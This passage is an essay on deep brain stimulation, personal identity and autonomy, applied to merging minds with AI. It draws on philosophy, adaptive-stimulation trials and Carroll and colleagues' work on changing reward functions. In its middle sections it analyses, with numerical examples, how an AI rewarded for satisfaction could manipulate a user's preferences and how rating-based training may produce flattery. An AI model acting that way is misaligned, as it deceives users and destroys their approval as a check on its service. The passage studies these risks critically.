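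The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. His "unwilling addict" craves a drug but wishes he didn't. On this view, a desire is fully someone's own only if they endorse it on reflection. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, compares the addict to an elderly DBS patient who developed aggressive sexual urges. Whenever he satisfied them, he returned to his normal self and admitted that he had urges he didn't want and couldn't control. Frankfurt's account sensibly implies that these urges weren't fully his own, because he rejected them.

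The Dutch patient's case is harder. While lucid, he endorsed having the stimulation on, but that doesn't mean he endorsed the grandiose ideas or the spending. He may have accepted them as side effects of the treatment that let him move, as people accept nausea from chemotherapy. While manic, he might have endorsed them wholeheartedly, because grandiose plans tend to seem excellent to the person who has them. A person's endorsement can't settle which of their preferences count if stimulation changes how they reflect as well as what they desire.

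On internalist accounts, autonomy depends only on how a person's desires and judgements fit together, while on externalist accounts it also depends on outside influences, such as where the desires came from. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* suggests that stimulation could arguably increase autonomy on an internalist account by strengthening a desire that the person endorses but that is too weak to make them act, such as a long-held wish to exercise. An externalist would ask whether the device had also produced the endorsement.

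Another test, from Pugh and co-authors, is whether a change fits the person's lasting values. In their account, some parts of a character are more or less fixed, but people can choose which of them to develop and which to play down. Even a radical change can be authentic if enough stable values and beliefs remain to make sense of it. To apply this test to the Dutch man, we would want to know what he cared about in the decades before he had electrodes. His choice fits if he had always hated depending on others, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of his life if he had prided himself on his good sense and on never owing anyone money.

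The advantage of this test is that it uses evidence stimulation can't alter, such as old letters and friends' memories. It is less helpful when people have good reasons to revise their values. If Janet was right that obsessive-compulsive disorder had made her adjust too much to other people, her old values were a poor guide to what she should want.

### Life stories and other people

The philosopher Marya Schechtman puts more weight on how a change came about. In her account, we create our identities through the stories we tell about our lives. Pugh describes two conditions for such a story: the person must be able to explain why they tell it as they do, and it must fit the facts about people and their surroundings. Schechtman thinks DBS can threaten a person's identity because a motive that comes directly from stimulation may have no explanation in the person's own life. The Dutch man could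 say that he bought something because the current was on, but that would give the cause of the purchase, not his reason for it.

Françoise Baylis, another philosopher, is less worried. She argues that the patient's consent to the treatment can supply the missing explanation. Most people would understand the story "I accepted the mania so that I could walk." She adds that if every event that disrupts a life story threatens identity, then so does illness, and the claim about DBS becomes trivially true. Consent explains his choice of treatment well, but it explains what he did afterwards less well, because agreeing to be manic doesn't explain why he wanted any particular thing while he was manic.

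Baylis also thinks other people help write the story, so a person can't decide alone who they are. This could have protected the Dutch man, because his family might have recognised that the grandiose plans were out of character when he could not. But relatives can be wrong or have interests of their own. The wife who preferred her husband "nice and docile", for example, would have given his doctors an unreliable account of his true self.

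Nyholm gives a more general reason to be careful with such judgements. Drawing on work with Elizabeth O'Neill and on experiments in social psychology, he argues that people tend to assign the traits they value to someone's "true self" and treat the traits they don't value as peripheral. A wife who says "that isn't really him" may therefore mean mainly that she dislikes the change. Pugh warns that if outsiders have too much authority over what a person's real values are, a choice will count as autonomous only when those outsiders think it is a good one.

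### Feeling like oneself and being in charge

Autonomy means governing one's life by reasons and values one accepts. Authenticity is the degree to which a desire or trait is part of who one is, and philosophers disagree about what makes it so. On an essentialist view, people have a fixed true self to discover, and a trait is authentic if it matches that self. On an existentialist view, people create themselves, and a new trait is authentic if they chose it or identify with it.

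Autonomy and authenticity usually go together, but they can conflict, and the philosopher Felicitas Kraemer discusses the Dutch case as an example. According to Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Kraemer thinks the patient's decision had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity. On that reading, he might have preferred the state in which he felt more like himself, even though he was less able to run his own life in it. The philosopher Walter Glannon interprets the case in terms of autonomy. Richter finds such interpretations somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer's conclusions depend on the testimony of a single patient.

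That criticism seems right, since the man may simply have wanted to get out of bed. But Kraemer's distinction is useful for thinking about merging. An interface could make the AI's contributions feel like the person's own, as Urban hopes, while leaving the person less able to govern their life by reasons they accept.

None of these accounts gives the doctors an obviously better procedure than the one they followed. The lucid man's choice had authority because he understood both options, whether or not he was the "real" one. The doctors could turn the current down and talk to him while it was not distorting his thinking. A person who has merged with an AI may not have a comparable state in which to answer, because a merger is supposed to be always on.

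### A change can happen without mattering

Much of the dispute about DBS and personality confuses whether the patient changed with whether the change matters morally. Pugh argues that researchers can't settle whether a change matters by measuring it more accurately. He describes a study of 27 people with Parkinson's disease in which interviews revealed important changes that the personality scales had missed. A better scale might have detected those changes, but it would not have shown whether they were a cause for concern.

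People also revise their life stories without brain stimulation. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, give divorce and widowhood as examples. They think doctors should ask whether patients experience a change as disruptive or liberating. This is a sensible question for a clinic, but the stimulation may also influence the patient's answer.

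Whether patients like a change doesn't settle its importance either. Like Janet, they can dislike a trait and still think it is truly theirs. Pugh also cites interviews suggesting that whether patients feel estranged or restored after DBS is linked to how they saw themselves and their illness beforehand.

Pugh's most useful distinction for merging is between a change in behaviour and a change in the values by which people judge their behaviour. A change in behaviour can do a great deal of harm but still leave the person able to object, whereas a change in values alters their grounds for objecting. The man with unwanted sexual urges could still tell his doctors that he wanted to be rid of them, and could weigh that against the benefits of treatment. If stimulation had also made him think the urges were admirable, he would have had no complaint.

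### Would the person still exist?

So far we have assumed that someone who changes remains the same person. Susan Schneider questions this in her book *Artificial You* (2019), excerpted in Nautilus, where she writes that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you".

This is a different kind of identity from the one in Schechtman's life stories. Philosophers call it numerical identity, and it concerns what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a product called Merge. Over five years, it enhances customers' brains and gradually moves all their mental functions to the cloud. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is:

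- On the psychological continuity view, people survive if enough of their memories, beliefs and personality carry over.
- On brain-based materialism, a person is the material of their body and brain, so replacing the brain with AI components would end them.
- If people have souls, they survive only if the soul stays with the enhanced brain and body.
- If there is no self, there was nobody to survive in the first place.

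Many supporters of merging hold a version of the first view, in which a person is a pattern that could run on a computer as well as in a brain. Schneider objects with a case from a science-fiction novel. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and upload the pattern to an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but wakes up in the scanner, still ill. The android has the same pattern and believes it is Jake. They can't both be him, so having the same pattern isn't enough to be the same person.

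The usual reply is that a merger would be gradual, and everybody changes gradually. Schneider herself notes that if a person were only the matter in their body at age six, they would have ceased to exist long ago. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes a view that supports this reply, on which a human organism persists as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough, even though none of its parts has to stay the same. If cells can be replaced by other cells, perhaps some could be replaced by electronics.

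This reply is a strong answer to the claim that any large change ends a person's existence, and it fits DBS well. Pugh thinks stimulation is highly unlikely to threaten numerical identity. On the biological view, the patient is plainly the same living animal. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's psychological view, people persist through overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. For a chain to hold, a person must keep at least half as many of these connections from one day to the next as nearly everyone normally does. Even the Dutch man in his manic state probably kept far more than that.

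But the gradual version of survival does little for someone who wants a merger to protect her values. Suppose an AI replaced 1% of the teacher's remaining memories, beliefs and desires every day. She would keep 99% from each day to the next, so Parfit's chain would never break. After 69 days, half of the originals would be gone. After a year, about 2.5% would be left. By this test, she might have survived, though she would care about almost nothing she cared about before.

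Survival is therefore necessary for alignment but far from sufficient. Schneider's argument is strongest against products like Merge, which replace the brain. It is weaker against an interface that adds electrodes and leaves the brain in place, which is closer to what Musk describes. Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" about the question. They also want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute, much as drug companies have to disclose medical risks, which seems a modest requirement given that customers might not survive using the product.

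### Satisfying a preference by changing it

People normally use their own satisfaction to judge whether an assistant has served them. This works fairly well as long as the assistant can't easily change what satisfies them, but a system that writes to the brain might be able to.

Suppose the teacher's merged AI earns reward for her satisfaction, minus a penalty for whatever it does. She wants to spend more Sundays with her father, who lives far away. The AI could help her visit him by reorganising her work, finding cheap trains and persuading her brother to share the driving. This would give her satisfaction worth 8, with a penalty of 10. Or it could change her preference so that she is content to stay at home, which would give her satisfaction worth 9, with a penalty of 1.

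Improving the world gives the system 8 − 10 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. Shifting the preference gives it 9 − 1 = 8, so the system shifts the preference even if it has no malice.

Lowering the deduction for honest help doesn't solve the problem. Even if the trains and the brother took nothing off the system's score, helping her would score 8, which only ties with changing her. A developer could penalise changing preferences, and any penalty above 8 would make doing nothing the system's best option. But someone would have to detect the change to penalise it, and DBS patients' experience suggests that the person whose preferences changed may not notice.

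If we asked the teacher afterwards, she would sincerely say that she was happy with how her Sundays turned out, so we could no longer use her approval to judge whether the system had served her. This undermines the direction assumption as well as stability. The system acts on her preferences, but only because it has given her preferences that are easy to act on.

An AI can change a person's preferences without electrodes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and wants it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it nags her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. An ordinary assistant has to do this through conversation, but a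 brain interface might make the same change easier to make and harder to resist.

### Earlier, later and jointly approved preferences

An obvious remedy is to specify whose satisfaction counts, and Carroll and colleagues provide a precise way to do so. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the available actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and the reward for each step. The rule for giving rewards normally stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same event can earn different rewards under different values of θ.

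The designer then has to decide which θ does the scoring. If *R*(θ, *t*) is the score that state of mind θ gives to step *t*, and there are *n* steps starting from 0, the main options are:

- earlier preferences: add up *R*(θ₀, *t*) over all the steps
- preferences at the time: add up *R*(θₜ, *t*)
- final preferences: add up *R*(θₙ, *t*)

The invented example shows how much depends on this decision. The table gives the satisfaction, before costs, that two versions of the teacher would assign to each action: the woman she is now and the woman the AI could turn her into.

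| Action | Cost | Score from the teacher now | Score from a teacher who no longer cares about visiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrange the visits | 10 | 8 | −1 |
| Make her stop caring | 1 | −5 | 9 |

**Earlier preferences.** If the teacher's current preferences set the scores, making her stop caring scores −6 after costs, so the system won't do it. It won't arrange the visits either if doing so costs 10. If a good interface helped it understand her wishes and cut that cost to 3, arranging the visits would score 5 and become the best option, which is the result most people would want.

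Following a person's earlier preferences goes wrong when they have good reasons to change. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if the teacher slowly came to want her Sundays for writing a novel, a system that followed the preferences she had when she merged would try to talk her out of it. Asking for her preferences again every year might not help, because the system could have kept them from changing.

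Judging by earlier preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every further step at −10.

Later preferences have the opposite fault. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob now scores an exposure at −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores he gives at the time of each exposure, its best policy for any plan longer than two steps is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. If only his final preferences count, the first exposure carries no penalty, and manipulating him is worthwhile even in a one-step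 plan.

A theorem in the same paper shows that this isn't peculiar to Bob. In simple cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them, a system that adds up the person's scores at each moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it. Suppose changing the teacher's mind was difficult and took 50 points off the total, but then gave her satisfaction worth 9 points every week, while the best honest help gave 8 points a week with no initial loss. The change would make up for the lost points after 50 weeks, and a merger would last for life.

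Planning over short periods avoids some of this, but a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait even when it makes users lose trust later. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already have these faults. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using the preferences people have at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles using their final preferences, which could help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

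**Jointly approved preferences.** Perhaps the system should do only what the person accepts both before and after their preferences change. Carroll and colleagues define a policy as unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. This standard rules out making the teacher stop caring, since she now scores that at −5.

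Unfortunately, it also rules out arranging the visits. The teacher who no longer cares would find them a nuisance and score them at −1. She doesn't exist, but she has a veto because the AI could bring her about. The more ways a system has of changing a person, the more possible people it must satisfy, so the only acceptable action for a very powerful system could be to do nothing. Doing nothing is also the only acceptable action in Bob's case.

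A designer might give the veto only to the states of mind the person would have had without the AI. This seems more reasonable, and Carroll and colleagues examine related proposals. But it gives up on the AI helping people become wiser than they would otherwise have been, and the AI can still push Derek into poetry if that is what he would have wanted anyway. It would also be very hard to know what someone who had been merged for ten years would have wanted without the merger.

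The Dutch patient's decision does better than the teacher's visits under joint approval. He chose stimulation while lucid and probably liked it while manic too. We can learn something from this agreement because he made the choice without the current that caused his mania. If an AI had shaped both a person's earlier and later preferences, we would learn much less from the agreement between them.

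Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of how to treat a friend whose preferences change. But people can manage without a theory partly because friends have only limited power to change what we want.

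### Teachers and therapists change preferences too

Defenders of merging can fairly reply that changing people's preferences isn't always wrong. A teacher may help pupils who hate poetry come to love it, and nobody thinks she has wronged their earlier selves. A therapist may help a client stop wanting a cruel parent's approval. Carroll and colleagues accept this point and observe that beneficial influence can be the main reason to use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

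They also show why it is hard to write the distinction into a reward function. If every number in Bob's case stayed the same but the AI introduced him to something worthwhile that he initially disliked, many people would approve of the influence. The difference between good and bad influence must therefore depend partly on facts that the scores leave out.

One candidate is the route the influence takes. Leuenberger distinguishes direct interventions, which alter mental states physically and bypass a person's thinking, from indirect ones, such as a conversation or an article, which the person can assess. She also considers how quickly a change happens, how clearly the person can see what caused it, and how actively they take part. Psychotherapy usually does well by these criteria. A client can also ignore a therapist's advice, as Leentjens and colleagues point out, whereas a DBS patient depends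 largely on the doctor to change the settings.

The route by which an influence reaches the brain can't fully determine whether it is manipulative. Propaganda can be manipulative even though it reaches people through their eyes and ears. DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder bypasses a patient's reasoning, but it isn't sinister when the patient has asked for relief from compulsions and so chose the direction of the change beforehand. If the teacher asked her AI to make her enjoy running, and it did, she could hardly complain of manipulation, but she could if she also lost interest in her father.

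The incentives of the person or system doing the influencing matter at least as much. The teacher's school doesn't pay her according to how easily her pupils are satisfied. If it did, she might do best by teaching them to expect very little. Her pupils also have some protection even if her motives are bad: they can argue with her, their parents can find out what she teaches, and they move on to another teacher at the end of the year.

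Richter suggests a standard for brain-computer interfaces that captures part of this. A device can acceptably make some decisions, but it shouldn't choose or reorder goals in ways that the patient can't understand, assess, challenge or interrupt. By this standard, an AI could tell the teacher that she seems exhausted and suggest fewer visits, but it couldn't quietly reduce how much she misses her father.

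Even that standard assumes that the teacher's judgment is her own. An AI that wrote to her brain could give her reasons for visiting less and also make those reasons feel convincing. She would think it over, find no fault in the argument and agree, which would look exactly like persuasion to her and to anyone watching.

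## Who decides when an algorithm adjusts the stimulation?

In adaptive stimulation, software adjusts the current from minute to minute without waiting for the patient or a doctor. This is the closest thing in medicine to an AI that writes to the brain. People still choose the software's target, mostly the manufacturer's engineers and the clinician, and patients can give their input at clinic visits.

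*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* points out that ordinary stimulation gets its feedback from the patient's own assessment. She tells the clinic that her legs feel stiff, and someone changes the settings. An adaptive device gets its feedback from the electrodes instead. This is much faster, but the current may now change because of something she hasn't noticed, or stay the same when something is bothering her.

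### How the loop works

In Parkinson's disease, the loop usually runs like this:

1. The electrodes record the combined electrical activity of the nerve cells around them.
2. The software extracts a marker from the recording. The usual one is beta power, the strength of the rhythm at 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tends to be high when a patient is slow and stiff.
3. The software compares the marker with a limit.
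4. It raises or lowers the current, within a range the clinician has chosen.
5. It starts again.

Little, Pogosyan and colleagues (2014) describe an early version in *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*. They filtered the signal around each patient's own beta peak and smoothed it to estimate its strength continuously. When the estimate crossed a set limit, the stimulator ramped up over a quarter of a second to a voltage they already knew was effective.

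*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of thumb clinicians use to set the thresholds. Suppose a patient's marker ranges from 100 to 200. A single-threshold device would typically have its threshold halfway, at 150, and switch to stronger stimulation whenever the marker rose above it. A dual-threshold device would have thresholds at 120 and 180. It would raise the current when the marker was above 180 and lower it when the marker was below 120, aiming to keep the marker in between. Single-threshold devices react to short bursts of beta activity, while dual-threshold devices update every few minutes and follow the slower effects of medication.

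Both devices are more like thermostats than chatbots. According to *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*, later systems will probably use machine learning to predict symptoms.

### What the trials found

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) tested adaptive stimulation in four men. NIH's *Self-adjusting brain pacemaker may help reduce Parkinson's disease symptoms* (2024) says the researchers first asked each man which symptom still bothered him most. They had planned to track a particular brain signal, but stimulation changed brain activity so much that they could no longer detect it. They searched the recordings and chose a faster rhythm, called gamma, that showed when the men's dopamine medication was working. According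 to Physics World's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson's disease symptoms*, the device then gave less current while the drugs were active and more as they wore off.

At home, the men alternated between adaptive and ordinary stimulation every two to seven days without being told which they were getting. Their most bothersome symptoms improved by roughly 50% compared with ordinary stimulation. Three of the four could often guess when the device was in adaptive mode because they felt better, which weakens the blinding. We also can't tell from four people how often adaptive stimulation would work.

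The larger trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on ordinary stimulation. Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, measured "on-time", the hours in a day when symptoms are under control without troublesome involuntary movements. A patient met the trial's goal if adaptive stimulation reduced their on-time by less than two hours a day, a limit the researchers added afterwards. The success rate was 91% with dual-threshold stimulation and 79% with single-threshold. There were no serious problems with the device.

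This shows only that adaptive stimulation is usually not much worse than ordinary stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that with the dual-threshold mode, 22 patients had more good hours than before and 13 had fewer. With the single-threshold mode, 13 had more and 16 had fewer. The average gain was between an hour and an hour and a half a day, mostly from the dual-threshold mode, and quality-of-life scores did not change. Of the 45 people in the long-term phase, 44 kept using adaptive stimulation, but patients who had gone back to ordinary stimulation could not enter that phase.

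Clinics have been able to offer adaptive stimulation since January 2025, according to Fleeting and colleagues, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved Medtronic's system that year. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) tested the commercial system in eight patients, who knew which mode they were in. Overall wellbeing improved across the group, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three patients. Six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

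The Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank, a yearly meeting of researchers, clinicians and companies, discussed these results in Florida in September 2025. One team reported a loop that changed the current with each step a patient took and reduced falls in a blinded comparison with ordinary stimulation. Another speaker, the neurologist Andrea Kühn, showed that one patient's beta power had drifted outside its limits over 60 days, so the device set the wrong current. Nobody knows why it drifted. Kühn's team also found that beta power falls during sleep, so a limit that works in the afternoon may be wrong at night.

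### Who sets the target?

Several people make decisions that together determine what the patient gets:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of signal can serve as the marker | Researchers and the manufacturer | Before the patient is involved |
| The limits for the marker | The clinician | At set-up, and again if the marker drifts |
| The highest and lowest current | The clinician, after testing for benefits and side effects | At clinic visits |
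| The current at this moment | The software | Many times a day |
| Whether to stay on adaptive stimulation | The patient, with the clinician | After trying it |

The software makes the most frequent adjustments, but it can change the current very little. Fleeting and colleagues report that the current varied over an average range of only 0.6 milliamperes in the eight patients who tried the commercial system. Getting the settings right took about seven sessions, so people still did much of the work.

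The patient's influence depends on how the clinic uses those sessions. In the trial with four men, the patients chose the symptom and the researchers found a marker for it. This is a good model for anyone who wants a brain device to serve its user's preferences. But a clinic could set the limits from the recordings alone, and the patient might not know that anyone had made a choice.

The choice of target is fairly uncontroversial in Parkinson's disease, because almost everyone involved wants the patient to move well. A target for mood is harder to agree on.

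### Loops for mood, obsessions and risk

Adaptive stimulation for mood is still at the research stage. Koeglsperger and colleagues find that beta power has limited and inconsistent links to mood, so it is not a suitable marker. At the Think Tank, the psychiatrist Valerie Voon's team described a better candidate, a slow rhythm called theta. They treated 26 people with severe depression by stimulating two brain structures involved in anxiety and reward. Theta recorded in one of these structures was associated with depressive symptoms and tracked passing anxiety, and long-term stimulation reduced theta. A device could in principle adjust the current to keep theta low, but the study did not show that this would work better than a constant current.

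Another team is placing up to 15 temporary electrodes in each patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to search for the best places to stimulate. A machine learning model was able to use the recordings to identify when symptoms were severe. Each patient had a different set of markers, although some features were common to several patients. A mood loop would therefore probably need to be trained separately for each person, using that person's own ratings.

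Fleeting and colleagues also report a preliminary finding that when electrodes connected to a brain circuit involved in depression, patients who had been very depressed tended to improve, but patients who had not been depressed tended to become depressed. A loop that helps a patient could therefore harm a healthy person who only wants to be a little more cheerful.

Voon's team has come closest to a loop that changes choices. They recorded from the subthalamic nucleus while people with Parkinson's disease played a card game with betting. Whenever theta activity rose about two standard deviations above its resting level, the device delivered one second of stimulation. Nine patients took fewer risks with this loop than with no stimulation. In an earlier experiment, stimulation timed to the moment of decision also reduced betting, even though no brain signal triggered it, so it isn't clear how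 much the loop itself contributed.

The limit of two standard deviations is a statistical convention, unrelated to how much risk these particular people should or want to take. That would hardly matter in a card game, but someone with such a device at home might turn down a new job and never find out whether the stimulation had changed their decision.

### A little happier

In one well-known case of ordinary stimulation, with no algorithm, a patient and a doctor openly disagreed about the target. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. He came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tested settings from 1 to 5 volts while the man rated his feelings out of ten.

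At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared, and he said it was like being high on drugs. Five volts felt "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level of both and didn't drain a $5,000 battery too quickly.

The next day, he felt fine but asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their mood to rise and fall with events. When Synofzik and two colleagues, Schlaepfer and Fins, discussed the case in 2012, they argued that doctors don't have to exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, much as patients don't set their own heart pacemakers.

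Lone Frank objects in Nautilus that most people know little about regulating a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. This is a good objection. The man also made his request at 3 volts, when he felt normal, so we can't dismiss it as a product of euphoria. But he had spent only a short time at 4 volts, and neither he nor Synofzik knew how several weeks of it would affect him. Synofzik and his colleagues didn't think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they thought the evidence of benefit was missing and the costs were high.

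A short trial with an agreed date for turning the voltage back down might have given both of them better evidence. Instead, the man went home at 3 volts, soon stopped coming to his check-ups, and was lost to follow-up.

But giving patients full control can seriously harm them. Nautilus also describes a 1986 case in which an American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus and a device that let her stimulate herself. She found the sensation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years, she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and developed an open sore on the finger she used for the controls. Her family eventually pressed her to get help. A device that automatically followed her moment-to-moment wishes would have delivered the same stimulation.

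If the man in Tübingen had had an adaptive device that tracked a reliable marker of happiness, Synofzik would have had to set a target level. The device would then have kept him there automatically, raising his mood on bad days and perhaps lowering it on good ones. The two would have had the same disagreement, but over a number in a menu that the patient might never have seen.

### When the marker and the patient come apart

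All of this assumes that the marker measures what people care about. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* notes that closed-loop systems already deliver insulin for diabetes. The assumption is fairly safe there, because high blood sugar is itself a large part of the problem. It is less safe for beta power, which matters to patients only because of the symptoms that come with it.

In an invented example, a woman with depression has a device that keeps a marker at 40 or below. On the days her doctors tested the marker, it was high whenever she felt low. Each milliampere of current lowers it by 10 points. She rates each day out of ten, and the table also shows what her rating would have been without stimulation.

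| | Marker without current | Current | Marker with current | Her rating without current | Her rating with current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A depressed day | 70 | 3 mA | 40 | 3 | 7 |
| Her daughter's wedding | 60 | 2 mA | 40 | 9 | 6 |
| A good day after the marker has drifted | 80 | 4 mA | 40 | 7 | 4 |

The device helps on the day she is depressed. At the wedding, excitement raises the marker, and the extra current dulls her enjoyment. On the last day, the marker has drifted upwards for reasons unrelated to her mood, and the treatment makes her feel worse. But the device's records look the same on all three days, because each time the marker reached its target of 40.

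If nine days in ten were like the first, she would still be much better off with the device. The danger is that nobody would find out about the other days from the data, which is also how the hospital's waiting list went wrong.

Real markers can mislead in similar ways. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and ordinary movements can contaminate the beta signal and trigger or suppress stimulation by mistake. Differences in beta explain only about 17 to 20% of the differences in symptoms between patients. But a loop follows changes within one patient, where the relationship may be closer. Beta doesn't track tremor, though, so a patient whose main symptom is tremor could have an excellent beta reading while still shaking badly.

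Even good hours are an imperfect measure of what patients want. About 45% of patients in ADAPT-PD preferred adaptive stimulation although it gave them less on-time than ordinary stimulation. They may have valued steadier days, fewer side effects at particular times, or a feeling of confidence that the diary didn't record. They also knew they were getting a new treatment and may have expected it to be better. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest using patients' own reports to help evaluate these devices, and perhaps to help control them. This would help the woman in the example, unless stimulation had also changed how she judged her days.

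Even with a better marker, people could disagree about when the device should adjust the stimulation. If the woman's father died, a perfect measure of mood would show that she was very sad. Her doctors might want the device to respond, because grief can turn into depression, but she might want it to make no adjustments for a month.

### What users say about control

People with DBS disagree about whether they would want such a device. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of interview and survey studies, reports that Klein and co-workers asked 15 people with ordinary stimulators about closed-loop and self-controlled versions. Some welcomed the idea and expected to be better able to express themselves. Others opposed it in principle or feared it would distort their sense of self. None of them had used such a device, so their answers may not predict how they would feel after a year with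 one.

Most patients have already accepted some loss of control. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* describes it as a paradox that patients with Parkinson's disease have to share control of the stimulator with a medical team to regain control of their bodies. This seems a reasonable trade, because a man who can walk to the shops again has more control over his life even if he doesn't know what current he is getting.

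The same trade may be less attractive for mood. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One imagined a patient saying "A tremor doesn't represent me" but seeing mood, anxiety and energy as much closer to the core of who they are.

Some users come to feel that a device is part of them. *Embodiment and Estrangement* reports interviews from the first trial of an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. One woman said the implant was like an alien at first, but later "it became me". She felt more confident and able to make decisions. Another patient, however, felt estranged.

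Her account is probably the best evidence for Urban's prediction that a machine could come to feel like oneself. It is also encouraging, because she felt more capable of making decisions. But her implant only gave her a forecast, and she decided what to do about it. An adaptive stimulator adjusts the stimulation based on its own readings, so it could feel just as much a part of the user while leaving them fewer of the decisions.

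### Who is responsible?

*Closed-loop neuromodulation* asks whether the clinician, the manufacturer or the algorithm's designer should be held responsible when an adaptive device makes a bad adjustment. Responsibility should depend mainly on who could have prevented the harm.

Suppose a patient's beta power drifts down over two months, so her device delivers too little current, and she stiffens and falls. If her clinic was warned of the drift but never reviewed the limits, the clinic is largely to blame. If the device couldn't warn anyone, the manufacturer should explain why. The patient might share some responsibility if she ignored repeated messages to come in. Blaming the software would achieve nothing, because it can't compensate her or be more careful next time.

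It is harder to say who is responsible for what the patient does. Some of Klein's interviewees worried that other people would hold the device responsible for their behaviour. A man could then blame his stimulator for a cruel remark that he meant. Patients could also lose credit for their good behaviour. If a loop like the one in the card game stopped someone from gambling, his wife might credit his doctor instead of him.

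To judge fairly, we would need to know what the device was doing at the time and how strongly that affects people's choices. We couldn't rely on his memory, because someone who doesn't notice a change in the current can't report it. A record of each adjustment would help, but it would show only that the current rose before he placed the bet, not that he would otherwise have kept his money.

Responsibility is even harder to assign if the software keeps learning. *From trade-offs to translation* argues that clinicians, manufacturers and developers should share liability, because fixed arrangements don't suit systems that keep changing after the patient goes home. This is sensible as long as the shares are clear, since otherwise each party can blame the other two.

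### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) would give the user a stronger claim. They discuss brain foundation models, which are large AI models trained on recordings from many brains and then adapted to particular tasks. Connected to an interface, such a model might interpret a person's brain activity and act on it within milliseconds. They propose that these systems owe their users fiduciary duties, like those of a doctor, lawyer or trustee: loyalty (acting only in the user's interests), care (acting competently) and confidentiality.

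Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the law imposes such duties when one party has power over another who can't easily check how it is used. A client can't tell whether a lawyer's advice is good, so the lawyer has to put the client first. A user of a brain interface is in a weaker position, since she can't observe how the system interprets her signals and may not notice when it influences her. They would build the duties into the system through a "guardian model" and suitable training, and support them with legislation and oversight bodies.

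The proposal handles conflicts of interest well. A company that used a mood implant to make people enjoy its advertisements would clearly break a duty of loyalty, even if its customers were delighted. Ordinary privacy law might not prohibit this, because the company could do it without disclosing anyone's data.

A duty of loyalty and care is less help when people disagree about what is good for the user. Synofzik, as a doctor, already owed his patient both. He may have fulfilled them by refusing the extra voltage, or he may have put his own idea of a healthy life ahead of the patient's. He couldn't work out which from the duty itself. The same problem would arise with a guardian model, and someone would have to decide what it should count as the user's interest.

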